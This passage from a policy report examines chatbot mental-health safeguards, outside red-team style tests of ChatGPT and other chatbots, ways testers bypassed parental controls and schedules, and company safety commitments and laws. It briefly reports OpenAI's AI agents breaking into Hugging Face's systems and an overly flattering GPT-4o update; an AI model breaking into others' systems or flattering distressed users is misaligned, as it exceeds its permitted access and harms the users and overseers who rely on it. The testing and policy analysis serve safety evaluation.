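| Fall in undesired replies, difficult cases | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |

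The most striking result, the jump from 27 to 92 percent, comes from tests that OpenAI built around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. OpenAI warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so the August model's score does not mean that it mishandled 73 percent of all conversations about mental health.

Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose two equally good models each give a bad reply in a random 10 percent of conversations. If testers keep only the conversations in which the older model failed, it will score zero on them and the newer one will score about 90 percent. Real failures are less random, so the effect on OpenAI's results was probably much smaller. But undesired replies about psychosis and emotional reliance fell more on the difficult cases than in real conversations. For self-harm, which OpenAI had been testing for longer,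 the two declines were nearly equal.

The 65 percent fall in real conversations is therefore a better guide to what users experienced, but OpenAI did not give the starting rate. Suppose each of the 560,000 weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania got one relevant reply. The update would have cut bad replies from 56,000 to 19,600 a week if 10 percent had been bad before it, or from 5,600 to 1,960 if 1 percent had been.

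The clinicians saw a smaller improvement than the automated graders, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which was older and more flattering. The clinicians worked with OpenAI and sometimes disagreed with one another, but their ratings are still good evidence that the replies got better.

Safeguards were harder to fix in long conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable on a set of difficult long conversations. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced another update for danger that becomes clear only gradually. ChatGPT could now use short, temporary notes about serious warning signs in earlier conversations, so that it might recognise the danger in a request that looked harmless on its own.

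In the company's tests of long conversations, safe replies rose by 50 percent in conversations about suicide or self-harm and by 16 percent in those about harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe replies rose by 39 percent for suicide or self-harm and 52 percent for harm to others. A score that rises by half must have started at two-thirds or lower, so ChatGPT must have been failing at least a third of the long tests about self-harm before the update. The October and May results do not contradict each other, because the tests used different conversations. But a company can truthfully report 95 percent reliability on one set of difficult conversations while its chatbot does badly on another.

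### What outside testers found

Early outside tests supported OpenAI's claim that its newer models were safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems, and Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, praised it for giving advice that fitted the user's symptoms instead of just recommending a crisis line. But it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on its earlier study also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, but weaker when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

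The following month, Common Sense Media and the Stanford lab published a broader assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Claude. Testers used accounts registered to teenagers to send thousands of messages that suggested distress. They found that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations that resembled how teenagers really use chatbots, according to Harrison Dupré's *Fundamentally Unsafe*. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) acknowledged that the chatbots now handled explicit talk of suicide and self-harm better, but still rated the risk "Unacceptable". The assessment came out 11 weeks after Meta announced its interim training for conversations with teenagers.

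Common Sense Media recommended that companies extend their safety work beyond suicide and self-harm to the other conditions that affect teenagers, or stop offering teenagers mental health support. Makers of facial analysis software had likewise improved most on the task that auditors publicised. Lawsuits over suicide may have led chatbot companies to concentrate on it, although the companies also had good reason to start with the danger most likely to kill someone.

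### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) comes closest to a before-and-after test of a single safeguard. The organisation had already been testing ChatGPT with teenagers' accounts that July and August. After OpenAI launched the teenage version on 18 August, the testers repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. They used more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch.

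Child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that replies to 201 of the mental health prompts should include a crisis resource, such as a helpline or a doctor. The table shows how often ChatGPT included each kind of help when it answered those prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis helpline | 33% | 23% |
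| Specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT probably recommended helplines less often after the launch, since chance would not usually produce a ten-point fall across 201 prompts. But chance could easily produce a three-point fall, so ChatGPT may have been just as likely as before to recommend a resource of some kind.

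The results also varied by subject. ChatGPT named a helpline in 63 percent of its replies about depression before the launch and 3 percent afterwards. For suicide and self-harm, the figure fell from 88 to 77 percent, while for substance use it rose from 4 to 58 percent. Replies about eating disorders named no helpline in either period, but they included some other resource slightly more often after the launch.

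Counting helplines is a crude way to judge a reply. Vasan had praised GPT-5 for going beyond a generic referral, but such a reply would score lower on this measure if it left out the helpline number. ChatGPT also recommended a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which called for one, and a teenager who sees a helpline too often may stop noticing it. The clinical reviewers thought much of what ChatGPT wrote after the launch was sound, and in some areas better than before.

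Other changes are harder to defend. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often about whether the user was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13 percent did. On matched prompts, the replies became about half as long, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade, which is too hard for many 13-year-olds. During one test conversation about worsening psychosis, ChatGPT asked the user to choose between two replies to help evaluate a new version. After its failed April 2025 update, OpenAI had good reason not to collect preferences in a conversation like that.

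OpenAI kept several of its promises about ChatGPT for Teens. The chatbot refused explicit sexual role play and generally did not help testers harm themselves or restrict their eating. But it still talked like a friend. OpenAI had said the chatbot would not imply that it had feelings, yet many of its answers to personal questions were almost the same as before the launch.

The comparison cannot show how much of the change the teenage version caused, because OpenAI also changed the models behind ChatGPT on 6 August, during the "before" period, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. Common Sense Media acknowledges that any model change between July and September could have affected its results. Testing adult accounts with the same prompts in both periods would have helped to separate the effect of a new model from that of the teenage version.

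Common Sense Media also has competing interests. It campaigns for stricter rules, but ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that it takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. It let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but kept control of the ratings. Its test leader, Tom Siegel, told NPR in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that teenagers should not use the product for now.

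### Alerts, age checks and time limits

Common Sense Media's testers linked more than a dozen new teen ChatGPT accounts to parent accounts, then explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. The parent accounts received no alerts, though parents would probably expect one if their child told ChatGPT about wanting to die.

Common Sense Media's testers received four alerts during their longer tests. Before the launch, one account produced two alerts in several weeks. One came three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. Another account produced two alerts after the launch, both within an hour of testing on the subject, which meets OpenAI's target. Common Sense Media concluded that the system responds to a history of worrying messages rather than to how serious a single conversation is.

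OpenAI also says that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and that most of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, but did not say how many. If there were only two or three, the test is weak evidence about how the system treats an established account. Even so, OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after reviewing the findings, so parents who linked an account during a crisis would have had no reason to expect a delay. The objection also applies only to the alerts, not to the results about replies.

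In the test of age prediction, testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, writing about middle school and other parts of a young teenager's life. Some said they were 13. ChatGPT mentioned their age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage version. The system relies partly on habits over time, so it may need more than a week. But Altman had promised that OpenAI would "play it safe" when it was unsure of someone's age, and that promise gives teenagers little protection if saying they are 13 does not create enough doubt to trigger the stricter settings.

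Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors took effect on time, but it too depends on identifying minors. When the company announced the ban, Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several families, said he had never seen a company take responsibility this way in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government. Megan Garcia was less impressed and, like Jain, wanted to know how the age checks would work. Jain also pointed out that the ban leaves the product's design unchanged for adults, some of whom are vulnerable too.

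Some controls were also easy to avoid. Raine, in *Questions for the Record*, cited a review by the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler, who bypassed ChatGPT's parental controls within minutes in October 2025. In 2026, Common Sense Media found simple ways around two of the schedules parents can set. These tests are not fully independent, since Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes the 2026 test as his own institute's work. A control that a determined teenager can avoid may still help a tired one stop chatting at midnight, but it will not reliably protect a teenager who is hiding a crisis.

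Another safeguard appeared as promised but had no visible effect. Testers asked ChatGPT to do their homework 80 times. It suggested its tutoring mode in 91 percent of cases but completed the assignment every time. Before the mode launched, it had completed about 80 percent of assignments. Reminders to take a break appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, and never in three-hour sessions split across several chats.

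OpenAI included parental controls in its video app, Sora, from the start, but they were limited. Common Sense Media reported that parents could turn off a few features but could not see what their teenagers were making or receive alerts about it.

### How many families use the controls

Parental alerts depend on linked accounts, and a teenager can end the link at any time. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* warned that parental controls do not help most families, because people do not understand or adopt them. That warning draws mainly on experience with social media.

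Adoption of parental controls can be low. In January 2024 Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States, or 2 percent, had linked their accounts to a parent's. If ChatGPT's controls were equally popular, and teenagers in crisis were as likely as others to have a linked account, even a perfect alert system would miss 98 percent of teenagers in crisis.

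Uptake of ChatGPT's parental controls could be much higher, because parents have heard more about the danger and OpenAI promotes the controls. But safeguards that work by default still have an advantage. A change to the model's replies affects every teenager who talks to it, while an alert helps only if the family has linked the accounts, the system detects the danger, a reviewer agrees, and the parent sees the message in time. If each of these four steps succeeded 80 percent of the time, the alert would help in only about 41 percent of cases.

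A test of Instagram also found that many announced safety tools did not protect teenagers. In September 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* with academic researchers and child safety groups. They examined 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers and judged that eight worked as advertised, nine reduced harm but had limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer available. Meta rejected the findings as misleading. The results show why a list of announced safeguards can become a poor guide to what a product contains a few years later. They don't measure how much of the promised protection teenagers received, because the count gives minor and major settings equal weight.

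### Evidence about harm to people

All of these tests used invented users or looked at the chatbot's side of the conversation, so they cannot show whether a safeguard helped anyone sleep better, tell a parent or survive a crisis. New lawsuits are not a good measure either, because a suit filed in 2026 may concern conversations from before the changes.

OpenAI's own data could give a better idea of whether the safeguards worked. Common Sense Media observed that the company introduced the teenage features gradually. If OpenAI chose the order at random, it could compare teenagers who already had the features with those still waiting. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of all weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the rate among teenagers were the same, the company would need about a million teenagers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall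 of one-tenth in that rate. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so it may well have enough teenagers for this comparison.

Even a clear fall in the signs of distress that OpenAI records would be hard to interpret. A teenager who knows that ChatGPT may alert a parent might stop confiding in it or move to another chatbot, and OpenAI would then record fewer signs of distress although nobody was safer. A better chatbot could also increase the number recorded by encouraging people to talk about suicidal thoughts they had been hiding. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to follow people outside the app, with their consent, using surveys or medical records.

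Common Sense Media complains that OpenAI has not published safety data for individual features that would let outsiders check its launch claims. There is good evidence that the October 2025 update improved ChatGPT's replies, but no comparable evidence on whether the parental controls reduced harm.

### Pressure to loosen the safeguards

After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users complained that the safer ChatGPT was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October, Altman said that users could soon choose a friendlier or quirkier personality, closer to what these users wanted, and that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". When he made that claim, OpenAI had not yet published its test results, and outsiders were still finding problems in long conversations.

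OpenAI also had commercial reasons to make ChatGPT more appealing. That month Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Platformer also reported the goal and said that use of ChatGPT had been flat since the summer.

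The memo is evidence that OpenAI's managers thought the safer model was hurting the business, but not that they removed a safeguard to meet the target, since a company can also attract users with faster answers or better search. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Code Red Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* described a later memo, from December, in which OpenAI promised greater speed and reliability but also more personalisation. The April 2025 update had shown that giving a chatbot a warmer personality is a riskier way to grow.

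OpenAI's later work does not suggest a general retreat from safeguards. It released the update for long conversations seven months after the "Code Orange" and the teenage version three months after that. In October 2025, it had promised to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed two sets of mental health tests, one using simulated users who try to provoke bad replies, and a separate test for users under 18. Keeping tests like these in the launch process may help users more than any single feature.

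In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would relax its rules on sexual content and let verified adults have erotic conversations, which many people had not expected. After critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The change would have ended a restriction that dated to the company's experience with Replika.

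OpenAI delayed its erotic chat feature twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the reversal to objections from all three groups. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the company said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Staff warnings and outside advice seem to have stopped the product before release, with help from investors, who may have worried more about the company's reputation than about its users.

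The Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that ChatGPT's adult-content option still had no launch date in September 2026 and that the old limits still applied. OpenAI has postponed the decision without ruling the option out, and can revisit it at any time.

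## Promises companies make to bind themselves

Chatbot companies can withdraw most of their safeguards whenever they choose, just as OpenAI can revive its plans for adult content. A precommitment is a step taken now that makes a safety measure hard or impossible to abandon later. In principle, a precommitment could get a company to act before anyone sues.

### Why anyone would give up a choice

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can gain by limiting their own options. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000 for it. The seller now has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale, because any higher price plus the lost bet would total more than the house is worth to the buyer. The bet works only if the seller knows about it and the buyer cannot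 get out of it.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed people who bind themselves against their own future weakness. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. A company's managers might similarly foresee that restricting a popular feature will be harder when usage is falling. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster cautioned that apparent self-binding is often one group binding another. For example, executives may make a safety promise that binds successors who never wanted it.

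A promise can also fail without anyone being weak or confused. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government can make the best plan available and still be tempted to break it later. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it says it will not pay for dams there. But once the houses exist, the government does better by protecting them, and people build because they foresee this.

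Before launching a feature for teenagers, a chatbot company gains by promising parents that it will withdraw the feature if it proves harmful, because more parents will then let their children use it. After a million teenagers have signed up, withdrawing the feature would cost the company revenue, and it no longer needs the promise to persuade their parents. Parents who understand this will ignore the promise unless something holds the company to it.

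### What a promise needs, and what breaking it must cost

To work like the buyer's bet, a safety promise must meet four requirements. It needs a measurable trigger, because a company that promises to act when a risk becomes "serious" can always decide that it hasn't. Someone outside the managers' control must be able to tell whether the trigger has been reached. The company must state its response in advance, because otherwise it could choose a token one, such as forming a committee. Finally, the company must lose something significant if it backs out.

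The basic cost model shows how large that cost has to be. In the earlier example, a safeguard costs $2 million a month and ordinarily saves the company $500,000, so the company waits. Suppose it has promised to introduce the safeguard. If it misses the commitment, someone detects this with probability q, and the company pays F for that month. It now acts if

c < p × r × L + q × F

With these figures, the company acts early only if $500,000 plus q × F exceeds $2 million, which means q × F must exceed $1.5 million.

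| Chance of detection (q) | Penalty the company must expect to exceed (F) |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1.5 million |
| 50% | $3 million |
| 10% | $15 million |
| 1% | $150 million |
| 0% | No penalty is large enough |

A promise therefore doesn't change the company's incentives if no one can observe whether it is kept. In that case q is zero, so q × F is zero even with a penalty of $1 billion, and the company again compares only $2 million with $500,000. The same is true if an observer can see everything but has no way to make the company pay.

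The formula also assumes that the company can't rewrite the promise. Suppose rewriting it would cost the company $10 million once in bad publicity but save $1.5 million a month. The company would recover that cost in under seven months. However large F is, the company will never pay it if it can amend the promise first. A strong commitment therefore needs a long notice period or something else that makes the promise hard to amend.

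Companies can avoid tough penalties for breaking promises by not making any promises. They will make demanding commitments only if they get something in return, such as contracts with schools, cheaper insurance or staff who want to work there.

### A worked example

A company might publish this commitment about its chatbot:

- Each week, outside clinicians grade 1,000 replies to users under 18 who showed signs of suicidal thinking, with names removed.
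- If 30 or more replies fail in each of two consecutive weeks, the company turns off open-ended role play for minors within 48 hours. It stays off until fewer than 15 replies fail in each of four consecutive weeks.
- For each month in which the company does not comply, it forfeits $2.5 million, which a trustee already holds, to a suicide prevention charity.
- The company can weaken these terms only after a year's notice.

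If turning off role play costs $2 million a month and the clinicians would catch three-quarters of any breaches, the expected penalty is 0.75 × $2.5 million, or about $1.9 million. That is slightly less than the cost of complying, so the penalty is not enough to make compliance the cheaper choice.

False alarms are manageable. If the true failure rate is 2 percent, an average week produces 20 failures, and the count will reach 30 or more by chance about once a year. Requiring two such weeks in a row reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 2 percent a year. If the true rate doubles to 4 percent, the rule has a more than 90 percent chance of triggering in the first two weeks.

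Disagreement between graders is a bigger problem. OpenAI's clinicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of replies, so a threshold of 3 percent would mean little if it counted every reply that one grader disliked. The commitment would have to count only clear failures, such as encouraging self-harm or ignoring a plain statement of intent. That would make the measure more reliable but exclude many mediocre replies.

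The company could also manipulate the sample. If signs of suicidal thinking are as rare among minors as OpenAI estimates they are among all users, finding 1,000 such messages would mean searching about two million, which requires a classifier. Suppose half of the messages are obvious and the chatbot fails on 1 percent of them, while the other half are subtle and it fails on 5 percent. The overall failure rate is 3 percent, enough to trigger the restriction. If the company raises the classifier's threshold so that only the obvious messages enter the sample, the rate falls to 1 percent even though the replies are no better. The clinicians would therefore need their own classifier and test accounts that the company could not recognise. They would also have to check that the company was not treating teenagers as adults, because those teenagers' conversations would never enter the sample.

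The rule does not cover harms that its designers did not foresee. It would have missed the delusions and flattery of spring 2025, because the obvious thing for a company to count then was bad replies about suicide. The company could let the clinicians raise any new danger and promise to answer publicly within 30 days, but an answer is much weaker than an automatic restriction.

The restriction could itself do harm, since some teenagers may depend on the characters they would lose overnight. Character.AI lowered its time limit in stages before it ended open-ended chat. A company could commit to a similar phase-out over two weeks, but this would leave a dangerous feature running for longer.

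### How real promises compare

No major chatbot company is known to have made a commitment like this about conversations with people in crisis. The promises they have made fall short in different ways.

| Promise | Trigger | Outside observer | Response | Cost of backing out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's parental controls, Sept 2025 | A deadline of one month | Anyone with an account | Named features | Embarrassment |
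| Rest of OpenAI's 120-day plan | None | Anyone, once a feature launches | As many improvements as possible | Almost none |
| Anthropic's policy before Feb 2026 | Dangerous capabilities | Few outsiders | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Reputation; Anthropic could amend it |
| Anthropic's policy since Feb 2026 | Dangerous capabilities, partly depending on competitors | Outside reviewers for some reports | Public goals, reports and narrower promises to hold back | Reputation; Anthropic can amend it |
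| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework since Apr 2025 | Dangerous capabilities in three areas | Few outsiders | Safeguards, with an exception if a rival goes first | Reputation; OpenAI can amend it |

OpenAI met its deadline for parental controls, the most precise promise in its 120-day plan. This may show that precise promises work, or that the company was precise only about a feature it had nearly finished. OpenAI launched its trusted contact feature after the 120 days, but this broke no promise because the company had never set a date for that feature.

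Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a much stronger commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Supporters hoped such policies would make companies build safeguards urgently, because the next model could not go ahead without them.

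There is some evidence that Anthropic's safety policy bound the company. In May 2025, without waiting for an accident or a lawsuit, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make weapons. But Anthropic kept its commitment partly by changing it. Eight days before the release, version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the required security so that it no longer had to stop certain insiders from stealing the model.

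In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to hold back whenever its safeguards were inadequate, even if competitors did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and puts commitments that depend on competitors in an appendix. The promise was easy to keep in 2023, when no model was close to the thresholds, and became hard to keep just as it began to matter, which is the problem Kydland and Prescott described.

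The same revision tightened Anthropic's reporting. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, and has rules for outside review. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the added transparency but noted that it still relied largely on self-reporting. GovAI preferred honesty about a company's limits to commitments that the company would not follow, though it feared that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Anthropic has kept revising the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has the same main sections but is the fifth version in under five months. Such frequent revision can help the policy keep up with the technology, but it makes the policy a poor way to bind the company.

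OpenAI had already loosened its comparable policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The revision moved the risk of manipulation out of the framework and into the company's terms of service, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had previously said it would release no model that posed more than a "medium" risk. After the revision, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. A company that makes such an exception is bound only until a less cautious rival releases a comparable model.

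OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also promised stricter standards for judging whether safeguards had reduced a risk enough. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, credited the company with covering the danger that a misaligned model could pose inside OpenAI before release. But it objected that the framework committed the company to little, because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

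In May 2026, OpenAI listed manipulation as a risk again, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, in a separate document called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) published it to explain how its practices fit new Californian and European rules, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Those rules are a likelier reason for manipulation's return than a change in OpenAI's views. The law can also make some published promises enforceable.

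Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's framework does much about everyday harm to users. Anthropic's deals with catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with new risks of severe harm. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named dangers that the company can measure. For example, OpenAI began releasing an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, nine days after revising the framework, but flattery was not among the risks that could trigger the framework's safeguards. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard tests, but a test becomes a commitment only if the company also says what score would stop a launch.

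### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He added that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

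If so, Anthropic made a sacrifice for safety before anything went wrong, which chatbot companies have rarely done. OpenAI's pause that summer was more typical. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI stopped training after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to stop.

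Anthropic may have faced outside pressure even without an incident of its own. Some of its leaders had signed a public letter asking for more coordination on the pace of AI, and Amodei announced the delay in an essay proposing new laws. The company may have delayed partly to show lawmakers that it was serious, which would not make the delay any less useful.

But the delay was a decision that only loosely bound Anthropic's future behaviour. The company said it now required a higher standard of alignment and security but gave no measure outsiders could use to tell when it had met that standard. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know that Anthropic had not just finished one stage of training and moved its computers to the next. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, which would mean q is above zero. The former OpenAI employee Steven Adler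 had made a similar criticism of an earlier slowdown, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. This promise has a clear trigger and a fixed response, and evaluators inside the company could check whether it is kept. But it has no stated penalty, and calling it an experiment makes it easy to end. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but only Anthropic can tell whether that condition has been met.

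The delay's benefits may also be small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) wrote that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered the original essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Using its own model, the group estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The delay changes nothing for people who use Claude today, because it concerned an AI model that did not yet exist.

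### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has done more to meet the need for an observer. In September 2026 Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, starting with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, though Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) noted that the company thought pooled or government funding would be better.

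A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced similar access for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR staff received company laptops, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in certain categories, including customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

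In November, the limits on publication affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give MPs the full report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

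METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without a reviewer, outsiders would probably not have known there was anything to dispute. The disagreement also shows that a trigger is hard to use when two well-informed groups can look at the same model and not be sure whether it has crossed the threshold.

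Some critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to its promises. Before the six staff started, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few people, that some of them had close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave them. The comparison with bank examiners is weakest on this last point, since a bank cannot dismiss its examiners and a regulator can punish the bank.

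In the cost model, evaluators raise q, the chance that a broken promise is detected, and leave F, the cost to the company if it is, roughly unchanged. Suppose F is $2 million in lost trust and evaluators raise q from 5 to 60 percent. The expected cost rises from $100,000 to $1.2 million, which is still less than the $1.5 million needed. A stronger penalty would have to come from a source other than evaluators. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

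METR's published work at Anthropic has also dealt with the dangers of very capable AI, not with how Claude answers distressed users. Clinicians with the same access could review those answers by grading the weekly sample in the example commitment, and they would have fewer trade secrets to redact.

### Why companies can't simply promise together

A joint promise would solve much of the cost problem. If every company adopted the safeguard in the earlier example, its monthly cost would fall to $500,000, which equals the ordinary benefit. Even a tiny expected penalty would then be enough to justify adopting it, while a company acting alone would have to expect a penalty of more than $1.5 million.

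American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down development. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The main evidence described in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) is a series of public statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to cooperate on a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

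*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself. As they read it, the law allows a company to promise restraint alone but forbids rivals from promising it together, even though a joint promise would be easier to keep.

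Antitrust plaintiffs may well lose, since several executives praising an essay is far from a binding agreement. But if companies did make such an agreement, a good motive would not necessarily make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Courts are more tolerant of technical standards that help buyers without restricting competition more than necessary. A shared test for chatbots' replies to people in crisis would therefore be easier to defend than an agreement to withdraw companion chatbots from teenagers, although the agreement might protect more teenagers.

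Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver before beginning. A company can also publish its own commitment and leave its rivals to copy it, which is how parental controls spread. Even the plaintiffs accept that companies may ask Congress for rules. A rule that applied to every company would remove the advantage of holding out without requiring the companies to agree with each other.

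## Rules, court orders and settlements that bind companies from outside

California and New York have begun to make binding rules for chatbots, and state attorneys general have used lawsuits to restrict Meta's social networks. A company can't rewrite a statute or a court order when usage falls, as it can its own promises. But these laws and orders still need a clear trigger, an outside observer and a penalty that matters, and each of the main American examples falls short on at least one of these.

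| Instrument | Trigger | Observer | Penalty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 (2025) | A user expresses suicidal thoughts | Users; a state office, from July 2027 | At least $1,000 per violation in private suits | No audit |
| California's SB 1119 (2026) | A new or substantially changed chatbot; danger to a minor | Auditors, from 2029; prosecutors | Up to $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child; damages | Late, confidential audits |
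| New York's S. 9051-B (2026) | A minor gets one of 12 banned features | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation | No audit or new right to sue |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk from the most powerful models | State officials; staff | Up to $1 million per violation | Companies write their own frameworks |
| *New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) | Proof of unlawful harm | The court | $375 million, plus a $567 million fund | No change to infinite scroll or autoplay |
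| Meta's settlement with the states (2026) | Fixed limits, some depending on rivals | An auditor and a committee of attorneys general | Contempt of court | No chatbot duties among the main terms |
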